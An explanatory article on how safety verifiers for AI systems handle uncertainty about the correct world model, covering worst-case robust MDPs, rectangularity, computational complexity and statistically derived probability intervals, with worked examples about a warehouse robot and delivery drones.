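# Verifying AI safety when the right world model is uncertain

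## What does a safety verifier check, and why is one world model not enough?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which engineers try to prove how likely an AI system is to cause harm, or at least to bound that likelihood mathematically. The proof applies to a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its environment, and not directly to the real world. A verifier is the procedure that computes or bounds the probability of harm under that model. Usually several world models fit what the engineers know, so they have to decide which ones the proof should cover. That decision can change the result from "safe" to "unsafe" even if the AI system stays the same.

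Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and set out three components: a world model, a verifier and a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. They begin their case for the approach with the weakness of testing. A million accident-free miles support a low estimated failure rate for a self-driving car only while conditions stay the same. If human drivers grow more aggressive around such cars, the estimate may no longer hold. A world model also depends on assumptions of this kind, but it makes them explicit so that other people can inspect them.

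Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative guarantee that rests on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model can be a single model, a set of models or a distribution of models. They leave this choice open, although each option leads to a different guarantee. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible.

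Their appendix puts the definition in symbols. Let S be the possible states of the world, A the actions open to the system, and O the observations it may receive. A world model is then a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)).

Here Δ(O × S) is the set of all probability distributions over the next observation and the next state, and P(…) is the collection of all sets of such distributions. So for each state and action, the model returns a set of distributions. If the set has one member, this is an ordinary probabilistic model. A larger set may be a credal set, which is a closed convex set of distributions used when nothing justifies picking one. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. The formal version allows sets of distributions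 but doesn't include weights over rival models, which are an option only in the main text.

Human behaviour is one reason to use a set of world models instead of a single one. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest specifying a class of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check every combination.

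### Harm probability in a Markov decision process

Much of the mathematics uses a simpler kind of world model, the Markov decision process (MDP). *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) defines an MDP as a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over next states. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. It may depend on the whole history or only on the current state, and it may include random choices. Once the policy is fixed, every event has a definite probability, including ever reaching a "bad" state.

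For a policy π that looks only at the current state and always picks the same action there, the probability h(s) of eventual harm from state s satisfies

h(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · h(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′, h equals 1 in harmful states, and h equals 0 once the task has ended safely. In words, the chance of harm from here is the average of the chances of harm from wherever the next step may lead.

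A warehouse robot's controller requests permission to take a shortcut, once, across an aisle where people walk. Harm means hitting someone, which happens only if a person steps into the aisle and the robot then fails to stop in time. Suppose the probability of a person stepping out is 0.01 and the probability of a failed stop is 0.1. The verifier works backwards to calculate h, the probability of harm. With a person in the aisle, h is 0.1, so at the start of the shortcut, h is 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.001.

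### Three models of the same shortcut

The figure of 0.001 depends on two estimated numbers in one model, which we call A. Two other models also fit what the engineers know. Model B describes a busier aisle, and model C describes the aisle at a change of shift, with a slippery floor. The engineers began with a prior, a set of initial probabilities for the three models, and updated it on the robot's logs using Bayes' rule. The last column shows the resulting posterior weights.

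| Model | Person steps out | Robot fails to stop | Probability of harm | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The specification permits a harm probability of up to 0.02. A verifier that checks only model A, the best-supported model, finds a probability of 0.001 and permits the shortcut. The shortcut would also pass under model B. Under model C, however, the probability of harm is 0.2, ten times the limit, and the certificate omits this result. An engineer who reads "harm probability 0.001, proved" cannot tell whether the other models give a similar probability or one two hundred times higher.

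Granting permission may still be the right decision. Model C has a one in a hundred chance of being correct, and a reasonable person might accept that risk for a single trip. But nobody decided whether to accept it, because the engineers discarded model C when they picked the model with the largest weight.

The weight measures how well a model accounts for the logs, not how much harm would follow if the model were true. If a robot has mostly driven in quiet hours, its logs will favour model A, and its engineers will learn little from them about shift changes. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, notes generally that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions. The policy can make the effects of such errors worse. Badings and colleagues note that optimal policies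 are usually highly sensitive to small changes in transition probabilities, and *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes severe losses of performance when a model's parameters are wrong.

Engineers can sometimes collect enough data to rule out all but one model. A camera over the aisle would probably do this within days. In other cases, the data that would distinguish the models come only from doing the dangerous thing, and the verifier has to give its answer beforehand.

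### Chance, doubt about the model, and Knightian uncertainty

Within each model, chance determines whether somebody steps into the aisle, but we also don't know which of the three models describes the aisle. Badings and colleagues call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, and illustrate them with a car. Applying the same force twice will not bring the car to exactly the same speed, because of countless small effects that nobody can determine precisely. A probability distribution describes this variation well. The car's mass, however, is a fixed number. Suppose the engineers know only that it lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, and nothing about which values are more likely. They could narrow the range with a good scale, but until they do, they have no logical basis for assigning probabilities to the values within it.

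The economist Frank Knight drew the classic version of this distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. Knightian uncertainty has since come to mean uncertainty to which no precise probability is assigned. In the shortcut example, the weights 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 make the doubt about the model Bayesian. Without those weights, there would be only a list of three possibilities, and the doubt would be Knightian. Dalrymple and colleagues describe handling both kinds together as a key challenge for world models.

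A 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, retold in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), suggests that the distinction matters even for a robot that asks only once. Knight himself thought it makes no difference to conduct in a single isolated case, since people turn their opinion into something like odds and act on it. In Ellsberg's experiment, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they assigned a single probability to each colour, the first preference would mean that black has a probability below 1/3 and the second that it has a probability above 1/3, so no single distribution fits both.

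Whether such people are making a mistake is still disputed. Their choices violate the sure-thing principle, an axiom of standard expected-utility theory which says that outcomes shared by two options should not affect the choice between them. Formenti still considers the choices defensible, at least when the stakes are high enough. The same disagreement arises in verification, where engineers who trust the three posterior weights can calculate with them, but those who think the weights come from an arbitrary prior need a rule that doesn't use them.

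All three models may also be wrong, for instance because none includes the forklift that uses the same aisle. Economists call this misspecification. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) studies decision makers who propose a set of models and fear that none is correct. The paper treats this as the normal situation for anyone who works with simplified models.

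People seem to treat the three layers differently. In *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023), 125 university students bet on the colour of a card for a prize of €20. In some rounds they knew the odds between two possible decks. In others they knew the two decks but not the odds, and in the rest the deck might be neither of the two. On average, the students would give up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid not knowing the odds, and a further 5.3% to avoid the chance of an unlisted deck. Follow-up experiments, one with risk professionals and one online, supported the distinction. These results describe how people behave, so they cannot settle how a verifier should work, but they suggest that a single figure for harm omits information that the people relying on it would want.

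### What the verifier can quantify over

Four symbols help describe the alternatives to checking one model. λ is the bound on the probability of harm that the verifier proves for the models it covers. α is the plausibility cutoff below which the verifier drops a model. β is the chance that the whole guarantee fails because the data or the sample was misleading. ε is the share of environments, weighted by probability, in which the proved bound may fail.

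| Rule | What the verifier quantifies over | The resulting guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | The best-supported world model | If this model is right, the probability of harm is at most λ. |
| Worst case | Every model in an uncertainty set | Whichever model in the set is right, the probability of harm is at most λ. |
| Posterior average | All models, weighted by posterior probability | Given this prior and these data, the probability of harm is at most λ. |
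| Most cautious plausible model | Every model that passes the cutoff α | Unless the data were misleading (chance at most β), the probability of harm is at most λ. |
| Credal set | Every distribution in a closed convex set | No distribution in the set gives harm a probability above λ. |
| Sample of environments | Environments drawn at random | Unless the sample was misleading (chance at most β), the bound λ holds in all but a share ε of environments. |

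The rules come from different literatures. The worst-case rule comes from the theory of robust MDPs, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) surveys its use in AI and in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems. The rule of using the most cautious plausible model comes from *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Benyamine and colleagues show that some of the rules have a common form. They treat the unknown transition probabilities as random, which makes the value of a policy random too, and summarise that value with a "risk measure". The expectation gives the average over models, the lowest possible value gives the worst case, and a chosen percentile gives a rule in between. If one model has all the probability, the result is the ordinary single-model calculation. They study reward rather than harm, but the choice has the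 same structure.

The quality of a proof is separate from which world models it covers, and Dalrymple and colleagues grade the two on separate scales. The verifier scale runs from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check. The world-model scale runs from 0, where the assumptions stay implicit in the training data, to 5, where the guarantee holds in all possible worlds and needs no model. An engineer could reach the top of the verifier scale using a learned black-box simulator, which is at level 1 on the world-model scale. In the warehouse, a flawless proof that the harm probability is 0.001 under model A establishes nothing about models B and C.

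Software verification has already produced a case of this kind. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes testing a version of the compression library zlib that had a correctness proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Running it on large numbers of machine-generated inputs exposed a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The error was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code on which the verified program runs.

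## What does a worst-case check over a set of models guarantee, and how is it computed?

A worst-case check finds the probability of harm under every model in an uncertainty set, the set of world models that the verifier treats as possible, and reports the highest. Write h(m) for the probability of harm that model m gives for the system's policy, and U for the uncertainty set. The worst-case bound is

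λ = max h(m), over all models m in U.

If the true environment is in U, the probability of harm is at most λ. For the warehouse shortcut, model C gives the highest probability of harm, so λ is 0.2. This exceeds the limit of 0.02, so the verifier does not permit the shortcut.

The worst-case check does not use the posterior weights. As long as model C is in the set, the check blocks the shortcut, whether C's weight is one in a hundred or one in a million. This will suit engineers who distrust their prior, but the result depends entirely on which models they include. Adding a model can raise λ but never lower it. One unreasonably pessimistic model can block almost everything, and if the set omits the true model, the check guarantees nothing. Deriving a good set from data is a separate problem, so we take the set as given for now.

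With three models, the verifier can do the calculation three times. More often the engineers know only a range, such as "a person steps out with probability between 0.01 and 0.4", which describes infinitely many models. A robust MDP represents them by giving each state and action a set of possible distributions over next states, instead of the single distribution in an ordinary MDP. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) independently show how to find the worst case without checking each model separately.

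### The robust Bellman equation

Their method treats the calculation as a game. The system acts according to its policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the worst distribution that the set allows. The probability of harm h(s) is still an average over the possible next states, but the adversary now chooses the weights:

h(s) = max Σ p(s′) · h(s′), over all distributions p in P(s, π(s)).

Here P(s, a) is the set of distributions possible after action a in state s, and everything else is the same as in the ordinary equation. This is the robust Bellman equation, written for harm instead of the rewards and costs in the original papers. To find the safest policy as well, engineers put a minimum over actions in front of the maximum.

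The simplest case is an interval MDP, where each transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. Suppose the robot now works in a longer aisle, where it may meet several people on one trip. Whenever the aisle ahead is clear, the robot meets a person with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and otherwise leaves the aisle safely. Once a person is in front of it, one of three things happens.

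| Next event | Lowest probability | Highest probability | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hits the person | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Person moves on, aisle is clear again | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Robot backs out safely | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The adversary computes the last column with a procedure from the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. It first gives every event its lowest probability, which uses up 0.65 and leaves 0.35. It then adds the rest to the events in order of how much harm they lead to, raising each to its highest allowed probability before moving to the next. Hitting the person comes first and reaches its limit with another 0.15. The clear aisle comes second, because the robot may meet somebody else there, and it gets the remaining 0.2, so backing out stays at its lowest probability.

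When the aisle is clear, the adversary sets the probability of a meeting to its maximum, 0.3. This gives h(person) = 0.2 + 0.5 · h(clear) and h(clear) = 0.3 · h(person). The solution is about 0.235 with a person in front of the robot and 0.071 with a clear aisle. A model near the middle of the intervals (0.2 for a meeting, then 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45) gives 0.022 for the clear aisle, and the most favourable model gives 0.005.

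In a larger model, the ranking of the next states depends on values of h that the verifier hasn't yet computed. Robust value iteration starts from a guess for h, applies the equation to every state, and repeats with the new values. The table shows the iterations for the clear aisle, starting once from a guess of 0 for both unfinished states and once from a guess of 1.

| Round | h(clear), starting from 0 | h(clear), starting from 1 |
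|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.210 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 5 | 0.069 | 0.076 |
| 6 | 0.070 | 0.074 |

Both columns approach 0.071, but only the right-hand one is safe to use before the values settle. If the limit on harm were 0.065, a program that started from 0 and stopped at round 3 would approve a policy that breaks the limit. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) points out that PRISM, a widely used verification program, stops once its values barely change, which can be too soon. The paper's solver computes a lower and an upper bound together, so the user knows the remaining error at every round. Starting from 1 can fail if the robot could circle forever between two harmless states, because each would keep the other's value at 1. The solver therefore merges each such loop into a single state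 first.

### Which shape should the set have?

Intervals limit each probability separately, so many probabilities can take their worst values at once. Nilim and El Ghaoui object in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that intervals can represent statistical uncertainty very poorly and lead to very conservative policies. Other uncertainty sets limit how far the whole distribution may differ from a central estimate. In the table, n is the number of possible next states.

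| Shape | What it contains | How the verifier finds the worst member | Cost of one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Distributions with each probability inside its own limits | Fill the most dangerous next states first | Sorting n values, then one pass |
| L1 ball | Distributions whose absolute differences from the estimate add up to at most d | Move up to d/2 from the safest next states to the most dangerous one | Sorting n values, then one pass |
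| Kullback–Leibler ball | Distributions whose divergence from the estimate is below a limit | Reduce to a problem in one variable and solve it by repeated halving | About n · log(1/δ) steps for precision δ |
| Wasserstein ball | Distributions that one can reach from the estimate by moving probability a limited total distance | Solve a linear program over the amounts moved | Polynomial, with about n² variables |

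The Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from an estimate q is Σ p(s′) · log(p(s′)/q(s′)). It is zero when the two agree and grows as p gives more probability to events that are rare under q. Nilim and El Ghaoui prefer sets defined by this divergence because they correspond closely to how well each distribution fits the observed transitions. They calculate that, over N steps and with total error ε, the robust calculation takes only about log(N/ε) times as much computation as the ordinary one.

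Unlike the other shapes, a Wasserstein ball accounts for how far apart the states are. Shifting probability from "stops 50 cm away" to "stops 40 cm away" uses up less of the allowance than shifting the same amount to "hits the person".

A fast update does not guarantee that the exact answer can be computed quickly. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) studies costs with a fixed discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less. It proves that the number of arithmetic steps grows only polynomially with the size of the model for L1 balls and for L∞ balls, which limit the largest single difference. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) had already covered the L∞ case. For L2 balls, which use ordinary Euclidean distance, deciding exactly whether the worst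 case reaches a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots reaches a given whole number. Computer scientists have looked for a polynomial-time method for the square-root problem since 1976.

This difficulty arises only when the worst case is extremely close to the limit, and a verifier that rounds the probability of harm up will at worst refuse a borderline case. Harm probabilities are not discounted, so the favourable results for L1 and L∞ do not directly apply to them.

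### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation lets the adversary choose again in every state. This requires rectangularity, the assumption that the unknown probabilities at different state-action pairs can vary independently of one another. Formally, the uncertainty set is the product of the separate sets P(s, a). Iyengar's proof uses this property. If today's choice doesn't restrict tomorrow's, the verifier can find the worst combination by working backwards one step at a time, taking the worst choice for tomorrow and then the worst choice for today. Iyengar warns that such an adversary is not always an appropriate model.

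Suppose a delivery drone is landing beside a footpath. With probability p, a gust makes it lean into the wind. If the next moment is calm, which has probability 1 − p, the drone overshoots and hits someone. The engineers know only that p is between 0.1 and 0.5.

If the same p applies at both moments, the probability of harm is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The model, however, needs two states, "no gust yet" and "gust has come", because the verifier has to keep track of what has happened. Under rectangularity, each state gets its own p. The adversary picks 0.5 for the gust and 0.1 afterwards, when it wants calm:

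0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.45.

If the limit were 0.3, the verifier would reject a landing that is acceptable for every possible value of p. The upper bound of 0.45 is still valid because the enlarged set includes all the consistent models along with the impossible ones, so rectangularity can only make a worst-case check more cautious.

The rectangular assumption sometimes leaves the bound unchanged. If harm needed two gusts in a row, the adversary would choose p = 0.5 both times, and the bound would be 0.25 with or without the assumption. Similarly, in the warehouse example, letting the two probabilities vary independently across the three models gives at most 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Model C already gives 0.2 because it has both the busiest aisle and the worst floor. Suppose instead that one model had a busy aisle with good brakes (0.4 and 0.1) and another had a quiet aisle with a slippery floor (0.1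 and 0.5). The true maximum would be 0.05, but the rectangular bound would still be 0.2. The assumption also doesn't loosen the bound when the probabilities really are unrelated, for instance because one concerns a motor and the other a visitor.

A weaker version, s-rectangularity, requires independence between states but allows links between the actions available in one state. These links don't matter for a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, since it never takes the other actions. A policy that randomises can benefit from them if the adversary has to commit to a model before seeing the action. In an example from the survey, two actions depend on the same unknown probability, and any change in it that makes one action worse makes the other better. The system can guarantee itself a reward of 55 if the adversary sees the action first and 75 if it doesn't.

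### Why the general problem is NP-hard

For small models, engineers can keep all the links between states and compute the true maximum, but no efficient general method is known. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, credit Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wiesemann and colleagues (2013) with proofs that the problem is NP-hard. Their own short proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in a list true, where a clause is a condition such as "x or y or not-z".

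The following construction encodes such a puzzle in a safety check. A model goes through the clauses in order, trying the terms in each clause one at a time. At the term x, it moves on to the next clause with probability p(x), and at "not-x" with probability 1 − p(x). If every term in a clause fails, the run ends safely. Harm occurs only if the run gets past the last clause. Each p(x) may be anything from 0 to 1, but it must be the same wherever x appears.

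If some choice of true and false satisfies every clause, the adversary can set each p(x) to 1 or 0 to match, and harm is certain. If no such choice exists, at least one clause has some chance of failing whatever probabilities the adversary picks, so the probability of harm stays below 1. A fast method for finding the worst case would therefore solve every satisfiability puzzle, along with many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Rectangularity makes the calculation easy by letting x have a different probability each time it appears, which removes the constraint that made the puzzle hard. But the adversary can then make every term true, even x and not-x together, so the bound is 1 for any list of clauses.

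*Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) studies models between these extremes, in which transition probabilities in different states depend on a common set of uncertain factors. This keeps some of the links between those probabilities and is one of several ways to reduce excessive caution.

### Does the environment stay fixed?

Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish between stationary and time-varying uncertainty. In the stationary case, the adversary chooses a distribution for each state and action once and must keep to it, like a floor that is slippery all day. In the time-varying case, it may choose again at every step, like a floor that somebody may wet or dry at any moment. This distinction concerns whether the same state behaves the same way on each visit, and it is separate from rectangularity, which concerns links between different states.

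A time-varying environment is allowed to stay the same at every step, so its worst case is at least as bad as that of a stationary one. Nilim and El Ghaoui consider the stationary problem hard to solve in general and use the time-varying value as an upper bound on the stationary value.

When a specification has no deadline, the two values usually agree, because the possible futures from a state are the same on every visit, and so the worst choice on the first visit is still the worst on later ones. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) shows that if linear inequalities define the sets, an adversary can maximise the probability of ever reaching harm by using the same distribution on every visit to a state. Meggendorfer and colleagues extend the agreement to curved sets such as L2 balls, as long as the sets include their boundaries and all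 distributions in a set allow the same next states.

When only harm before a deadline counts, the worst case can be higher if the model may change at each step than if it stays fixed. Suppose a drone has to wait on its pad for two more minutes, and only harm within those two minutes counts. In each minute, a north wind would blow it into a fence with probability 0.2, while an east wind would snap its tether with probability 0.4, causing a crash in the next minute. A steady north wind gives a probability of harm of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. A steady east wind gives 0.4, because a tether that snaps in the second minute causes a crash only after the deadline. An east wind that turns north after one minute gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. Engineers who know that the wind is steady could certify 0.4, but the usual backward calculation gives 0.52 because it picks the worst wind separately for each minute.

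For discounted costs, Nilim and El Ghaoui show that this gap shrinks geometrically as the deadline gets later. The survey adds that the fixed and changing cases can also differ, even under rectangularity, if the system can observe its state only partly.

### What current solvers can handle

Checking a policy is easier than finding the best one. For a fixed policy, Asadi and colleagues reduce the check to a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. The program treats probability as a flow, with one unit entering at the starting state. Whatever flows into a state where the process has not ended must flow out again, in proportions that match one of the distributions allowed there. The program finds the largest amount that can end up in harm.

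Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for choosing the best policy, at least for the broad class of specifications in that paper. Such a method would also solve stochastic parity games in polynomial time, a long-standing open problem. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, finds that discounted rewards have a similar divide between checking a policy and choosing the best one. A verifier that receives a finished policy only has to check it, which is the easier task.

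Solvers tend to do better than the theoretical limits suggest. In the experiments on discounted costs, policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, needed at most a few dozen rounds on four standard benchmarks with up to 256 states. The theoretical bound was several orders of magnitude higher.

In *IntervalMDP.jl*, Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) use a graphics processor to handle many states at once, which is possible because each update treats the states separately. They tested their program on 35 interval models. On the largest, it took 30 seconds on a graphics processor and 372 seconds on an ordinary processor, while PRISM took 1,235 seconds. The table compares their program with two other recent solvers, all running on machines with 16 GB of memory.

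| Solver | What it computes | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mathiesen and colleagues | Worst-case probability of reaching a goal within 200 steps, for intervals | Tens of millions of transitions in 30 seconds |
| Meggendorfer and colleagues | Lower and upper bounds on long-run values, for intervals, L1, L2 and other shapes | Over a million states in under a minute |
| Asadi and colleagues | Exact value and best policy, for L1 and L∞ balls | About 1,200 states within 120 seconds |

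The rows come from different benchmarks, so they give only a rough idea of relative speed. Meggendorfer and colleagues tried IntervalMDP.jl on four of their own models, and it ran out of memory while loading each of them, probably because it stores every transition explicitly. Exact answers take a lot of computation, but how much also depends on the structure of the model. On a grid world where each action has at most three outcomes, an older method that turns the robust MDP into an explicit game solved instances with more than 10,000 states within the same 120 seconds. That method ran out of time at a few hundred states when actions had many outcomes.

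Six variables with ten possible values each produce a million states, and a robot among people needs far more than six variables. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses models that describe each variable separately instead of listing every combination. Another common approach is abstraction, in which engineers merge similar states and widen the probability intervals until they cover the differences between the merged states. The uncertainty set must then cover both the engineers' simplifications and their ignorance of the environment. A coarser abstraction is faster to check, but its wider intervals tend to raise λ, and a policy that would pass in the detailed model may fail in the simplified one.

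## How does data turn into a set of plausible models?

Engineers who can watch a system run can build the uncertainty set from their observations. They count how often each action in each state led to each next state, put an interval around every transition probability, and run the worst-case check on the resulting interval MDP. If the intervals are wide enough, the interval MDP contains the true MDP with probability at least 1 − β. This approach belongs to statistical model checking, where papers often write δ instead of β.

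### Bounding one probability

Suppose a robot has stopped in time in all of its 1,000 braking tests. The observed failure rate is zero, but a brake that fails once in 2,000 stops would produce the same record more often than not. The exact method, also called Clopper–Pearson, finds the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record. After n tests without failure, this is the rate u for which

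(1 − u)ⁿ = β.

For n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, u is about 0.0030. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have a probability below 5%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound, the observed rate plus √(ln(1/β) / 2n), which is 0.039 here. This bound is much higher because the inequality covers averages of any bounded quantity and doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. Reaching 0.003 this way would take about 166,000 tests without a failure. Even so, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, found few verification papers that used anything else. They recommend the exact method or a corrected version of the Wilson interval. They also warn that several textbook intervals reach their stated reliability only on average over all possible failure rates. A verifier doesn't know the true failure rate, so it needs that reliability at every possible rate.

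### Dividing β among the transitions

The worst-case bound is only certain to hold if every transition's interval is right. For a model with K transitions, engineers therefore allow each interval at most a β/K chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one is wrong is then at most the sum of these chances, K × β/K = β. This argument, called the union bound, works even if the errors are related.

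The table gives upper bounds for β = 0.05 when no test has failed.

| Tests per transition | Method | One transition | β divided among 100 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Exact | 0.0030 | 0.0076 |
| 1,000 | Hoeffding | 0.039 | 0.062 |
| 10 | Exact | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| 10 | Hoeffding | 0.39 | 0.62 |

Dividing β among the transitions raises each bound modestly. Even with a million transitions, the exact bound after 1,000 clean tests of each would be only 0.017. Dividing the data raises the bounds far more. If the engineers have 1,000 tests in total and spread them over 100 transitions, each transition gets ten, and its bound is 0.53.

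Engineers can divide β among fewer intervals by leaving out those they don't need. If an action has only two possible outcomes, an interval for the probability of one also determines the interval for the other. If the outcome from a state is certain whatever the probabilities are, no interval is needed there. Meggendorfer and colleagues combined these reductions with better intervals on nine benchmark problems and matched the precision of the standard method with 2 to 134 times fewer samples.

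The warehouse shortcut needs only two intervals, one for the probability that a person steps out and one for the probability that the robot then fails to stop. Suppose a person stepped out in 10 of 1,000 logged crossings, and the robot failed to stop in one of those 10. Each interval gets half of β, or 0.025. Only the upper ends matter, because harm increases with both probabilities.

| Event | Observed rate | Exact upper bound |
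|---|---|---|
| Person steps out | 10/1,000 = 0.01 | 0.0183 |
| Robot fails to stop | 1/10 = 0.1 | 0.445 |
| Harm | 0.001 | λ = 0.0081 |

The bound is below the limit of 0.02, so the verifier permits the shortcut. Most of the gap between 0.001 and 0.0081 comes from the braking probability, for which there were only ten trials. The engineers would learn nothing more about the brakes from another thousand crossings in which nobody stepped out.

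### What β means

β is a property of the procedure for collecting data and computing intervals. Whatever the true MDP is, if engineers repeated the whole procedure many times, at most a share β of the resulting sets would miss it. Once they have a particular set, it either contains the true MDP or doesn't, and β is not the probability that it doesn't.

Suppose a workshop tests many brakes 1,000 times each. Unknown to the engineers, 90% of the brakes fail at a rate of 0.004 and the other 10% at a rate of 0.0001. A bad brake has a 1.8% chance of passing every test, which gives an upper bound of 0.0030, below its true failure rate. A single failure raises the bound to 0.0047, which is high enough. Over all brakes, the procedure is wrong 1.6% of the time, well within the permitted 5%. But only about 10.7% of all brakes pass every test, and these include the 1.6% for which the bound is wrong.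 A brake that passes every test therefore has a 15% chance of being bad.

A Bayesian who knew the proportions would calculate this 15% directly. A 95% credible set contains models whose posterior probabilities add up to 0.95, so for a brake with a clean record it would have to include the rate of 0.004. Such a set does describe the particular case if the prior is right. The two kinds of set can look identical. For example, if every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the 95% credible upper bound after 1,000 clean tests is also about 0.0030. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid credible intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for systems in general, but they accept such intervals when a prior is known.

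### Checking again as more data arrive

If the first bound is too high, the natural response is to collect more data and recompute it. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, built a method that repeats this loop and can stop at any time with a policy that is robust for the current intervals. They tried two kinds of interval. One used Hoeffding's inequality. The other moved each end of an interval by the rule

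new end = (n × old end + k) / (n + N),

where N is the number of new trials, k is the number that led to the next state in question, and n is the number of trials that the old interval counts for. The intervals started at [0.0001, 0.9999]. The initial n was 10 if the data agreed with the interval and 5 if they contradicted it, so that surprising data had more influence.

In all six test environments, with 100 repetitions each, the updating intervals led to an optimal policy first. They also adapted when the researchers changed the transition probabilities partway through. The researchers left Hoeffding intervals out of that experiment because their guarantee doesn't hold once the probabilities change.

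Later work found problems with both versions. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that the updating intervals cannot support a guarantee at level 1 − β. The rule's upper bound depends on the chosen n but not on β. After 1,000 clean tests, it is about 0.005 with n = 5 and 0.001 with n = 1.

The Hoeffding version reuses the whole of β each time it computes new intervals. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this error in six papers, including the one by Suilen and colleagues, and conclude that it invalidates their correctness proofs. If one interval is right 95% of the time after 1,000 samples and another is right 95% of the time after 2,000, the chance that both are right may be below 95%. A program that keeps computing new intervals until the result looks good enough therefore has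 many chances to be wrong. Kueffner and colleagues prove that, for the usual types of interval and a small enough β, some true probabilities will certainly fall outside the interval at some point if sampling continues forever. They could not reliably make the Hoeffding-based programs fail, because those intervals are so wide.

One remedy is to divide β among the checks as well, for example by giving the i-th check 6β/(π²i²), since these shares never add up to more than β however many checks there are. Another is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − β, so engineers can check after every sample and stop whenever they like. Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on standard benchmarks by how many samples each needed relative to the best method for that benchmark. Their best confidence sequence needed 1.3 times as many on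 average, and the only earlier method they considered sound needed 50 times as many.

### States that the data never reached

If the logs contain no trial of an action in some state, the probability interval for each next state that the engineers cannot rule out stays at [0, 1]. The adversary can then send the system directly to any of those states, including any harmful ones.

In the shortcut example, all 1,000 crossings took place in quiet hours. The calculation assumed that the next crossing would have the same probabilities, which is why it excluded the busy, slippery aisle of model C. Suppose the engineers now make the shift change a separate state, and that the timetable puts 3% of future crossings there. The worst-case probability of harm in that state is 1, so

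λ = 0.97 × 0.0081 + 0.03 × 1 ≈ 0.038.

This is almost twice the limit, and nearly four fifths of it comes from a state the engineers have no data on. More crossings in quiet hours can't bring λ below 0.03.

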